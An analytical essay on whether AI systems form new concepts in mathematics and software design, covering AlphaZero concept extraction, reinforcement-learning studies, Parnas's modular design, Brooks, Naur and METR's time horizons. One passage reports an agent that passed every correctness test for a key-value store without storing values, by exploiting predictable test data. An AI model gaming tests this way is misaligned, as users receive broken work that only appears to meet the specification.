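*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier 2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, divides AI's mathematical results up to August into two groups. Some were counterexamples, found through learned intuition combined with extensive search. Others applied known techniques to problems on which specialists had not thought to use them. None required an extensive new theory, and the essay concludes that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a mathematical problem.

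Many failures also lie behind the successes. In *Large Language Models in Math*, an assessment of his own use of models, the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) warns that the celebrated results obscure a low success rate on problems that people have reason to think are hard. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from the problems of Paul Erdős. He posed thousands, so many failed attempts could have gone unreported.

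It is less clear how much searching a typical success takes. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding its ten August solutions took about $2,000 worth of model output at an existing model's prices, or about $200 per problem. That hardly suggests brute force, though the estimate leaves out any problems the model failed to solve. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents and several million dollars, and Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function came after 650 failed ideas.

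The first premise therefore still fairly describes much of the evidence in December 2026. But it doesn't imply that models form no concepts, because a concept found after many failures is still a concept. OpenAI's models probably found both the growing number fields and the criterion for non-sofic groups through wide search, and mathematicians have since reused both. Schneier accepts that choosing the right direction and recognising an unexpected connection are forms of creativity. Human creativity also depends heavily on recombination, as in Descartes's coordinates.

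The contrast also makes mathematicians sound more alike than they are. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from people who want conceptual understanding because it helps them solve problems to people who solve problems because it helps them understand. Gowers doesn't think either attitude is the right one.

### Learning discovery from finished proofs

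A textbook proof that dominoes can't cover the damaged chessboard starts by colouring the squares. It leaves out the arrangements tried first and the reason colouring came to mind. Gowers argues that models learn mostly from "tidied up proofs" like this, which contain little information about which directions looked fruitful.

He acknowledges that people don't learn much from other researchers' experience either, but he thinks they manage because they learn by doing research themselves. Models now learn partly by doing too. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, a model learns from its failed attempts as well as its successes, which is a kind of practice that the published literature doesn't provide.

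Through practice alone, Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero arrived at ideas that people also use. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could nevertheless predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that people did not have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can pass to another player or program to help with a task. They assumed that the network represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity, which can be written as a list of weights, v. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior sequence it had also considered.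 Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the network's activity at the same point in each sequence. They looked for the v with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point compared. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching signal and adding the results. A further requirement, left out here, prevents the useless answer in which every weight is zero. Keeping the total weight small favours concepts that involve only a few signals.

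Most directions found this way would be worthless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning examples of it helped another program improve faster at similar positions. It also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. In one example that passed both filters, most strong players would continue a direct attack on the black king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow plan is the only one that keeps its advantage.

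Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied positions that illustrated the new concepts. Schut and colleagues report in a summary that all four got better at solving such positions. The study was preliminary, and with only four players it is hard to tell whether they learned particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's general style. Still, the result is good evidence that a network can contain useful chess knowledge that the best human players lack.

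In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess program that, unlike AlphaZero, is built on the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% from its deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The lower accuracy fits that description, but it shows only that familiar concepts are harder to identify there, not that better ones have replaced them.

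These studies greatly weaken the second premise. A system doesn't need a record of how people discovered things if it can practise with reliable feedback. However, the concepts in AlphaZero are implicit. The researchers had to extract them and found them hard to label without oversimplifying, so the grandmasters learned from examples. AlphaZero's training didn't require it to produce the explicit definitions that mathematicians need.

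### What a correct answer leaves out

AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of games, but it still formed concepts because an idea that helps in thousands of positions contributes to thousands of wins. The same can happen in mathematics if a way of thinking helps with many training problems. The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that rewards for correct answers can't produce concepts.

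The argument is stronger for definitions that people will use later. A model is rewarded when its proof passes the checker, which could be decades before anyone learns what the definitions in it are good for. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of this, including one of whether a second model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding final answers isn't enough to ensure reasoning that can be verified and that affects the answer. A model could therefore be rewarded for a solution containing a definition that contributed nothing to it.

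This may help to explain a weakness that Pixton noticed. Many of his own research problems ask for a good formula for some quantity, or a nice description of some object, and he found that models have more trouble with these than with statements to prove or disprove. Consider a much easier question of that type, which is to find a good formula for the sum of the first n cubes. Both of these are correct:

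n⁴/4 + n³/2 + n²/4

(1 + 2 + … + n)²

A checker would give both formulas the same reward. But the second is better for most purposes, because it connects the sum of the cubes with the sum of the numbers themselves and is easy to remember. For n = 3, the cubes add up to 1 + 8 + 27 = 36, which is (1 + 2 + 3)². To train a model to prefer the second formula, somebody would have to score how good a formula is, which raises all the difficulties of measuring interestingness.

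Pixton estimated that models sped up his research by no more than about 15%. He found them good at checking whether he had missed something simple, but poor at explaining mathematics. Once, a model offered a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation that was new to him. The other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or wrong justifications, and after a few days he replaced those steps with his own argument.

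This is one person's experience from August, and he expects other people's experiences to vary greatly. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in October that models could produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can produce a publishable theorem in an hour and still be unable to supply the formula a particular mathematician is looking for.

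### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The third premise has led to a more technical dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only sharpens the ones it acquired from text. If it only sharpens them, a model could hardly learn to form new kinds of concepts this way.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model, one that has not yet had this training, might have a 1% chance of solving each of two problems in a single attempt, and so a 92% chance of solving each at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its single-attempt chance to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%, while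 pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained ones used. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because on 24 of 25 school problems that a base model rarely solved, it reached a correct answer through sound reasoning at least once.

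Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify a mechanism that limits ordinary training. In a common method, a model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution with reward r gets the score

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If three of eight answers to 17 × 24 are right, the average is 0.375. The right answers score about 1.29 and the wrong ones about −0.77, and these scores determine how the weights change. But if all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a problem requires a definition that the model never thinks of, this kind of training can't teach it that definition.

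As a remedy, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability and gave it worked solutions to 20 of them before each round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary training had lowered it by half a point. This shows that training can extend a model's range, but the new patterns came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that a model can learn new patterns from a stronger one. Cai and colleagues also cite other researchers who report that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do.

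In October, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the sharpening explanation more directly in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They first tried to match this by increasing the probability of the base model's likeliest answers, so that an answer twice as probable as another became sixteen times as probable. This did not consistently improve results on such hard problems.

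They then let the base model write the solutions, but replaced its next word or word fragment with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

One of their examples shows what a well-placed choice can do. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy

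12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side equals (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so at least one of the brackets must be zero. The first gives 51 pairs and the second gives 67. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117 rather than 118. The base model missed this overlap, while the trained model and the mixture checked for it.

Small models can therefore gain a lot by making a few decisions differently. This looks like learning an implicit concept, but one opening word accounts for a third of the gain, so not all of it comes from mathematical judgement. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model, so training still seems to reduce variety somewhat.

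The dispute partly depends on what counts as new. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so the question only makes sense for a realistic number of attempts. Concept formation likewise concerns what people can easily state or find. If a base model produces an idea once in a billion attempts, training that makes the idea routine adds an ability in any practical sense. These experiments mostly used competition or school problems and models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so they can't settle what larger-scale training does. They do support a narrower version of the third premise, that training on rewards can make a useful idea more common only after the model has hit on it or a teacher has supplied it.

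### A nose for promising directions

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Gowers uses "nose" to mean the ability to sense when one is making progress, which lets a mathematician abandon most branches of a search early. He thinks people may keep an advantage on problems whose solution lies deep in a tree too large for any computer to search, if a mathematician with a good nose can find it.

An exercise for first-year students illustrates this sense of progress. The task is to show that among any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n + 1, two have no common divisor above 1. One can put the numbers into groups:

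{1, 2}, {3, 4}, …, {2n − 1, 2n}, {2n + 1}

Neighbouring numbers have no common divisor above 1, so choosing both members of a pair is enough. Otherwise, because there are n + 1 groups, the choice must include exactly one number from each. It then contains 2n + 1 and either 1 or 2. Since 2n + 1 is odd, it has no common divisor above 1 with either of them.

Vatter, in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, gave this exercise to two models from 2025. The faster one almost always found the groups but never completed the proof. The slower one usually found the groups too, saw a gap in its proof, failed to repair it, and started again with a different approach that worked. Vatter would expect a person to sense that the first approach was nearly finished. The example is dated, since current models solve much harder problems, but Gowers described a similar weakness in August. When he gave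 GPT-5.6 Pro open problems, it often reported reducing a question to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times with no obvious progress.

Gowers argues that more computing power might not help, because a solver that can explore many dead ends gains little by learning to avoid them. This weakness shows only on deeper problems, where even a huge increase in speed extends the search by just a few steps. He suggests changing the rewards so that a model loses credit for exploring too many dead ends or for taking an answer from the literature.

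Good judgement could also emerge as developers scale models up, and Gowers thinks this might happen within a year or two. His own research is a reason to take this possibility seriously. In his September essay, he recalls that his Cambridge group tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it, but language models then proved such theorems without the group's insights. He calls this the "bitter lesson", a term for the repeated finding in AI that general methods with more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge.

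Earlier sceptical claims have not held up well. In April 2025, FQxI's *How Good Are LLMs at Maths and Physics?* quoted the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim as calling models "pretty terrible" near research level, though he found their rate of improvement astounding. At the time, people on internet forums could still argue that no model had produced a novel insight. Gowers recalled in May 2026 that when models began solving Erdős problems, it was possible to laugh this off because many of the answers were already in the literature. Later results cannot reasonably be dismissed for that reason.

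The results since August also weaken the claim that models lack judgement, though people chose much of the direction for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. Claude made decisive choices in the Riemann proof, but its earlier result on the zeros is better evidence of independent judgement because the human help was mostly encouragement. That result came after hundreds of failures, however, so it doesn't show that Claude can prune a search tree as well as the best mathematicians. The fourth premise still holds as a doubt about the hardest problems, but no longer as a general claim that models have no judgement.

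### The cap-set standard

Gowers also says that a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that models had cleared the hurdle. The problem generalises a question about the card game SET. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three values for each. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The question is how many of the 81 cards one can lay out without a set, and the maximum is 20.

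The cap-set problem asks how this maximum grows for cards with n features. Before 2016 the best upper bound was only slightly better than 3ⁿ/n. A short argument using polynomials then lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ. For 100 features, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is about 1% of the cards and the new one about 0.02%. Gowers recalls that the method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a burst of work followed as people discovered what else it could do. He adds that such a method should seem natural in hindsight but be hard to stumble on.

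This is a demanding test of concept formation because it requires reuse as well as surprise. Three results from models come closest:

| Result | In its favour | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number fields of growing degree (May) | People soon used them on questions about sums, polynomials and waves | Specialists saw a natural extension of Erdős's grid, and similar towers of fields already had other uses |
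| Exponent of matrix multiplication (October and November) | It replaced a bound that had taken decades to reach, and many researchers had expected a different answer | Evidence that the method works on other problems |
| Chains of theta lifts (November) | Their length surprised even Alpöge, and they also work for related zeta functions | Uses further afield, and a short explanation of the hardest step |

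None of the three clearly meets the whole standard yet. The first was already known when Gowers set the standard, and he evidently didn't think it was enough. The other two are so recent that their lack of wider uses means little. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, referring to a move by AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players in 2016. The proof may be as surprising as that move, but a single brilliant move doesn't show that other people can use the idea behind it.

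The Next Web predicts that if a proof does meet the standard, people will argue about whether the method was already in the training data. Gowers foresaw this difficulty and suggests giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models with limited access to the mathematical literature, then looking for a pattern in what they solve. That would make it harder to explain a surprising idea as something the model had read.

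It also matters that he set his standard before the autumn's results. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, defends changing standards after the fact when the question is what mathematics is worth. If somebody invented alchemy, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for marking down gold the same day. Now that models can produce proofs easily, mathematicians have good reason to value proofs differently, but not to change the definition of a concept whenever a model seems to have formed one.

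Schneier's claim that no AI has built a substantial new conceptual framework has held up so far this autumn. The Riemann proof could still disprove it if mathematicians find a connected set of new definitions in the code and begin to ask different questions because of them.

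## What choosing a software architecture involves

Dividing a program into parts is much like choosing definitions in mathematics. Each part is a module, which Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treats as a responsibility that someone takes on rather than a stretch of code. A module's interface is everything the rest of the program may use it to do or assume about it. An abstraction is an interface that leaves out how the work gets done. For example, a Python programmer can write `sorted(names)` to put a list in order without knowing the sorting method. Parnas, Clements and Weiss, in *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*, use "abstraction" and "information hiding" as two names for one technique.

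A program's software architecture is its division into modules and the choice of what each module hides from the others. In *Software Architecture*, Garlan uses the term more broadly to include how the parts communicate and which machines they run on.

### An index of shifted lines

Parnas's example is a program that lets people look up a title by any word in it. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then prints all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. From the titles "Elements of Geometry" and "Theory of Numbers" it produces:

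```
Elements of Geometry
Geometry Elements of
Numbers Theory of
of Geometry Elements
of Numbers Theory
Theory of Numbers
```

A reader who remembers only the word "Geometry" from a book's title can find the book under G. A good programmer could write the indexing program in a week or two, but Parnas asks readers to treat it as a large project and compares two ways of dividing it into modules.

One design gives each step of the work its own module. An input module reads the lines into memory, packing four characters into each cell. A shift module makes a table of where every shifted line starts, an alphabetiser sorts the table, and an output module prints the lines in that order. A fifth module, master control, runs the other four in turn. Small experiments suggested that most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

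In this design, several modules work directly on the packed characters. Each cell holds four characters, so counting from zero, character 10 is in cell 2, because 10 divided by 4 is 2 with a remainder of 2. If somebody later switches to one character per cell, that calculation becomes wrong everywhere it appears.

The other design starts from a list of decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and each module hides one of them. A line storage module provides a function CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r, and only this module contains the calculation with cells. A shifter module provides a similar function for the shifted lines. Other modules can call this function as if every shifted line were in memory, even if the shifter works out each character on request. The alphabetiser provides ITH(i), which gives the i-th shifted line in alphabetical order.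 The other three of the six modules handle input, output and master control.

### Counting the cost of change

Parnas lists five decisions that people may want to change later. His discussion gives these numbers of modules to alter:

| Decision that changes | Design by steps | Design by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | 5 | 1 |
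| Packing four characters into a cell | 5 | 1 |
| Making a table of shifts instead of storing the shifted lines | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole index in advance | 2 | 1 |

The fives stand for his phrase "every module". The 2 is a minimum, because the output module in the design by steps relies on the alphabetiser having finished.

A user would notice none of this. Parnas points out that the two designs could even produce identical machine code, because a tool can replace each call to CHAR with the calculation behind it, just as a mathematician can replace a defined word with its definition. The designs differ only in the text that people read and edit, so even a complete set of tests could not distinguish them.

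The difference appears later, as the cost of changes. For a design D, one can write the expected total as

C(D) = B(D) + n₁c₁(D) + n₂c₂(D) + … + nₘcₘ(D)

where B(D) is the cost of building the program, nᵢ is the number of times people expect to make change i, and cᵢ(D) is the cost of making it once. Suppose that altering a module takes a day. People expect to change the input format twice, each of the two storage decisions 0.5 times on average, and each of the last two decisions 0.2 times. Leaving out B, the costs are:

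By steps: 2×1 + 0.5×5 + 0.5×5 + 0.2×3 + 0.2×2 = 8 days

By hidden decisions: 2×1 + 0.5×1 + 0.5×1 + 0.2×1 + 0.2×1 = 3.4 days

Hiding the decisions is worthwhile here if it adds less than 4.6 days of development. If only the input format ever changes, the extra work is wasted. The computer scientist Peter Naur warns in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers must design, test and describe every piece of built-in flexibility, although its usefulness depends entirely on future events.

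The ranking can also reverse if people expect other kinds of change. In *An Introduction to Software Architecture*, Garlan and Shaw consider adding new functions, such as leaving out lines that begin with "of" or "the". They rate the design by steps higher for this, because a new module can work directly on the shared data. With hidden decisions, programmers have to alter existing modules or add new ones that slow the program down. If people expect four such additions, each taking one day in the design by steps and three in the other, the totals become 12 and 15.4 days. These judgements are rough, though. Earlier in the same text, Garlan and Shaw write that the design by steps does not make it easy to add new functions.

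The sum also leaves out the option to reject a change. People can try out a new version of a module and keep the old one if it was better. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, valued this freedom with methods for pricing financial options, and their results for the index program agreed with Parnas's. Suppose that replacing either of two modules is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10. If people can decide about each replacement separately, each attempt gains 5 on average, for a total of 10. If they must accept or reject both together, the four equally likely results are 20, 0, 0 and −20, and the average gain is 5 because they would reject the loss.

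Even an expert can design a module that hides too little from the others. Parnas's shifter guaranteed that the shifted lines would come in a particular order. The other modules didn't need this guarantee, and it ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start. Parnas calls this a design error. He had more success with a program for translating a notation for algorithms. The same division into modules suited a compiler, which translates a program before it runs, and several interpreters, which translate it as it runs. Many of the routines needed only slight changes, so the division was a reusable concept.

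### Deciding what to say

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s, thought that choices like these were the hard part of programming. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) separates accidental difficulties, which come from the tools of the day, from essential ones, which are inherent in the software. Waiting hours for a computer to run a program was an accidental difficulty, while working out which data the program needs, how they are related and what should happen to them is an essential one.

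If accidental work takes up a share a of the total time, removing all of it makes the job faster by a factor of

1/(1 − a)

If *a* is one half, the job gets done twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine tenths, and Brooks believed it was already well below that. He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. He included artificial intelligence, because the hard thing was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

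*The Specification Paradox* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, which make code easy to produce but leave requirements and architecture largely to people. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) likewise lists designing abstractions and keeping a program modular among the work that remains.

However, the formula limits only tools that don't affect the essential work. A language model can also propose requirements and interfaces, and only experiments can show how good its proposals are. Faster coding may help with the essential work too. Brooks argued that clients can't completely specify a modern program until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended building prototypes. Clients can try many more prototypes if each one takes an hour to build instead of a month.

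In his earlier book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks argued that a system should follow one set of design ideas, even if that means leaving out some good features. He called this conceptual integrity. Suppose a program moves deleted messages to a bin but erases deleted contacts for good. Either rule is reasonable, but users and programmers have to remember which applies where. In *Mythical Man Month*, Fowler (2026) considers conceptual integrity perhaps the book's most enduring lesson.

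Brooks saw that conceptual integrity was hard to achieve in large systems. An extract in the University of Warwick's *Conceptual Integrity* describes a "cruel" dilemma: the best designs come from a few good minds, but a large system needs many people to finish it on time. Coding agents could ease this by letting one designer direct far more work, if they keep to the design. A more basic objection is that a design can be consistent and still be wrong. If every part of the newsletter program identified subscribers by name, the program would have conceptual integrity but would confuse two people called Ana.

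### The theory in the programmers' minds

Naur went further than Brooks and argued that the main product of programming is what he called a theory, held in the programmers' minds. Programmers who have the theory can explain how the program corresponds to the world, justify each part of it, and see how best to modify it to meet a new demand.

Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and notes on the design, but several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Group A's members spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without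 group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective. Naur notes that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, all correct, so tests would not have warned them.

He concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team should usually write the program again. Open-source projects provide some evidence against this. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 had lost all their core developers. New developers took over 128 of these, or 41%. Those surveyed said the main barriers were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code, rather than trouble understanding it.

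Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *Myth* on 36,464 projects, most of them less popular, and found a survival rate of only 27%. Neither figure directly measures how often newcomers recover a theory. Many projects probably die because nobody needs them any more. A project also counts as surviving if a newcomer becomes one of its main authors, which the newcomer can do by rewriting the code, as Naur advised. His "strictly impossible" still looks too strong, since a few newcomers who learned a program from its text would be enough to refute it.

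Naur's claim matters more now that agents write so much code. The blogger Sean Goedecke also thinks Naur overstated the difficulty, but observes that an agent has to rebuild its theory every time it starts. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that language models have no theory in Naur's sense and so cannot replace programmers. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) also starts from agents' lack of memory between sessions, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the theory has to be kept outside their minds, mainly in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) puts more trust in well-written prose. Group B had both code and prose and still missed the design, so writing more down may not be enough.

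A coding agent may hold part of a theory of the program, in Naur's sense, while it works. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple measurements of a model's internal activity reveal properties of the program it is editing, and even of later versions it has not yet written. This internal information resembles an implicit concept that guides the agent's edits. To have a full theory, the agent would also have to justify the design and understand the activity that the program serves.

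### When the specification is wrong

Good modules, like good definitions, are valuable because people can reuse them. But a theorem stays true, while a payroll program that is correct in December can be wrong in January because the tax law has changed. Brooks observed that all successful software gets changed, partly because users who like it invent new uses for it. Mathematicians also revise their statements, as the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue did with polyhedra, but changes in outside circumstances such as tax law don't force them to.

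A specification can also be wrong from the start. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The test values followed a predictable sequence, so the program saved only the sequence's starting point and regenerated each value when a test read it.

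Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. In this case, nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever value it receives, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to. The model gap is the difference between the conditions that developers assume and the real ones. In this case, the difference was that real users' values don't follow a predictable sequence.

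A proof of correctness would have closed neither gap, because it takes the written requirements and the assumed conditions as given. The agent's program could be proved correct if the requirements mentioned only the predictable values. A more detailed specification might have caught this problem, but someone would then have to check it against what people want. There is no complete record of what they want, because people often discover it only when they see a program do something else.

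Both gaps can close when the task has strict limits. A circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers, each from 0 to 255, should output

(x + y) mod 256

for each of the 65,536 possible pairs. If that is all anyone wants, the formula states it completely. A customer who also cares about speed or heat needs further requirements, and the gaps can open again. Krentsel and colleagues count mathematics among the fields with such limits. Specialists could therefore agree on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it, which is rarely possible for a program that handles subscribers or refunds.

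Proofs that take less time and money may still help people improve a specification. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, John D. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, used an old rule of thumb to estimate that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper. OpenAI's model took 17 hours, though one reader estimated that the cost fell only about tenfold. Another reader pointed out that such proofs make it easier to revise what people wrote down. The key-value store's developers would first have to notice that their specification doesn't require the store to return every value exactly as it received it. They could then add that requirement and ask an agent for a new program and a new proof.

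## How well coding agents design software

Coding agents do best when somebody has already decided what counts as success. The research organisation METR tracks their progress on such work by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

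METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures. If h is the horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, a curve of the usual shape puts the agent's chance of success at

1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. It is one half when t equals h. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 7 hours.

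These chances are averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The length of the time horizon is also less certain than its growth. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of METR's 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

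METR's standard tasks are self-contained, come with precise instructions, and have results that a program can score. Whoever writes the instructions has already dealt with much of what Brooks called the essential difficulty of software. METR warns that most jobs don't consist of such tasks, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

### Work without an answer key

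Kinniment and colleagues also gave models some tasks that depend on judgement, including designing new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on this task, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had now reached "borderline above the bar". The bar was evidently lower than the standard METR sets for its own work.

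Designing an evaluation resembles designing a program, because somebody has to decide what to measure and which results to treat as equivalent before anyone can check anything. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Faisal notes that this makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Models also fell short on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

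Companies also report that people are closely involved in work done with AI. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Across Google, models were already writing 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers reviewed what the models wrote (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*).

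These numbers are compatible, since a model can write nearly all the text of a change that a person planned. "Steer or contribute" covers both an engineer who chooses how to divide a new system into modules and one who tells an agent to rename a variable. So we can't tell from the 88% how often people supplied the design, or how often an agent would have chosen a good one without them.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) estimated time horizons from two companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models gave about 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

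Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Part of it may instead arise because some of the tasks that employees give to models are impossible for anyone. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall, and models may be that reliable only on very short tasks. Employees may also give models the tasks they themselves are stuck on. But even a large correction for these effects would probably leave the internal horizons well below the extrapolated ones.

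### Teaching a program to build its own library

Before language models became good at writing code, researchers were trying to automate one part of software design, the creation of reusable functions. In library learning, a system solves many small programming tasks, looks for structure that the solutions share, and rewrites them around new functions. The best-known example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021.

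Shared structure is often hard to see in the text of two programs. These Python functions add one to every number in a list and double every number:

```
def add_one(xs):
    return [] if xs == [] else [xs[0] + 1] + add_one(xs[1:])

def double(xs):
    return [] if xs == [] else [xs[0] * 2] + double(xs[1:])
```

Both deal with the first number and then call themselves on the rest of the list. A library can hold that pattern once and leave the operation f open:

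```
def each(f, xs):
    return [] if xs == [] else [f(xs[0])] + each(f, xs[1:])
```

With `each` available, the other two functions only have to supply "add 1" and "multiply by 2", and any later function that treats every item alike only has to supply its own operation. DreamCoder started with a few basic operations on lists and found this function, which programmers usually call `map`. In Boden's terms, the idea was new to the program but not new in history.

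To decide which functions to keep, DreamCoder looks for a library L that makes this total small:

size(L) + size(p₁|L) + … + size(pₘ|L)

Here size(p₁|L) is the size of the shortest version of the first program that the system can find when the program may use the library, and likewise for the other programs. DreamCoder calculates sizes from probabilities, so a program to which it assigns a high probability counts as short. The total has the same form as the description-length score for definitions, but a computer can calculate it because the sizes refer to a particular programming language and a limited set of rewritings.

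A better library also makes the next round of tasks easier, because solutions become shorter and take fewer steps to find. Between rounds, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict which library functions a new task will need. The functions are explicit concepts, and the network's predictions are implicit ones. People still chose the basic operations and the tasks, and these choices made some functions much more likely to emerge than others.

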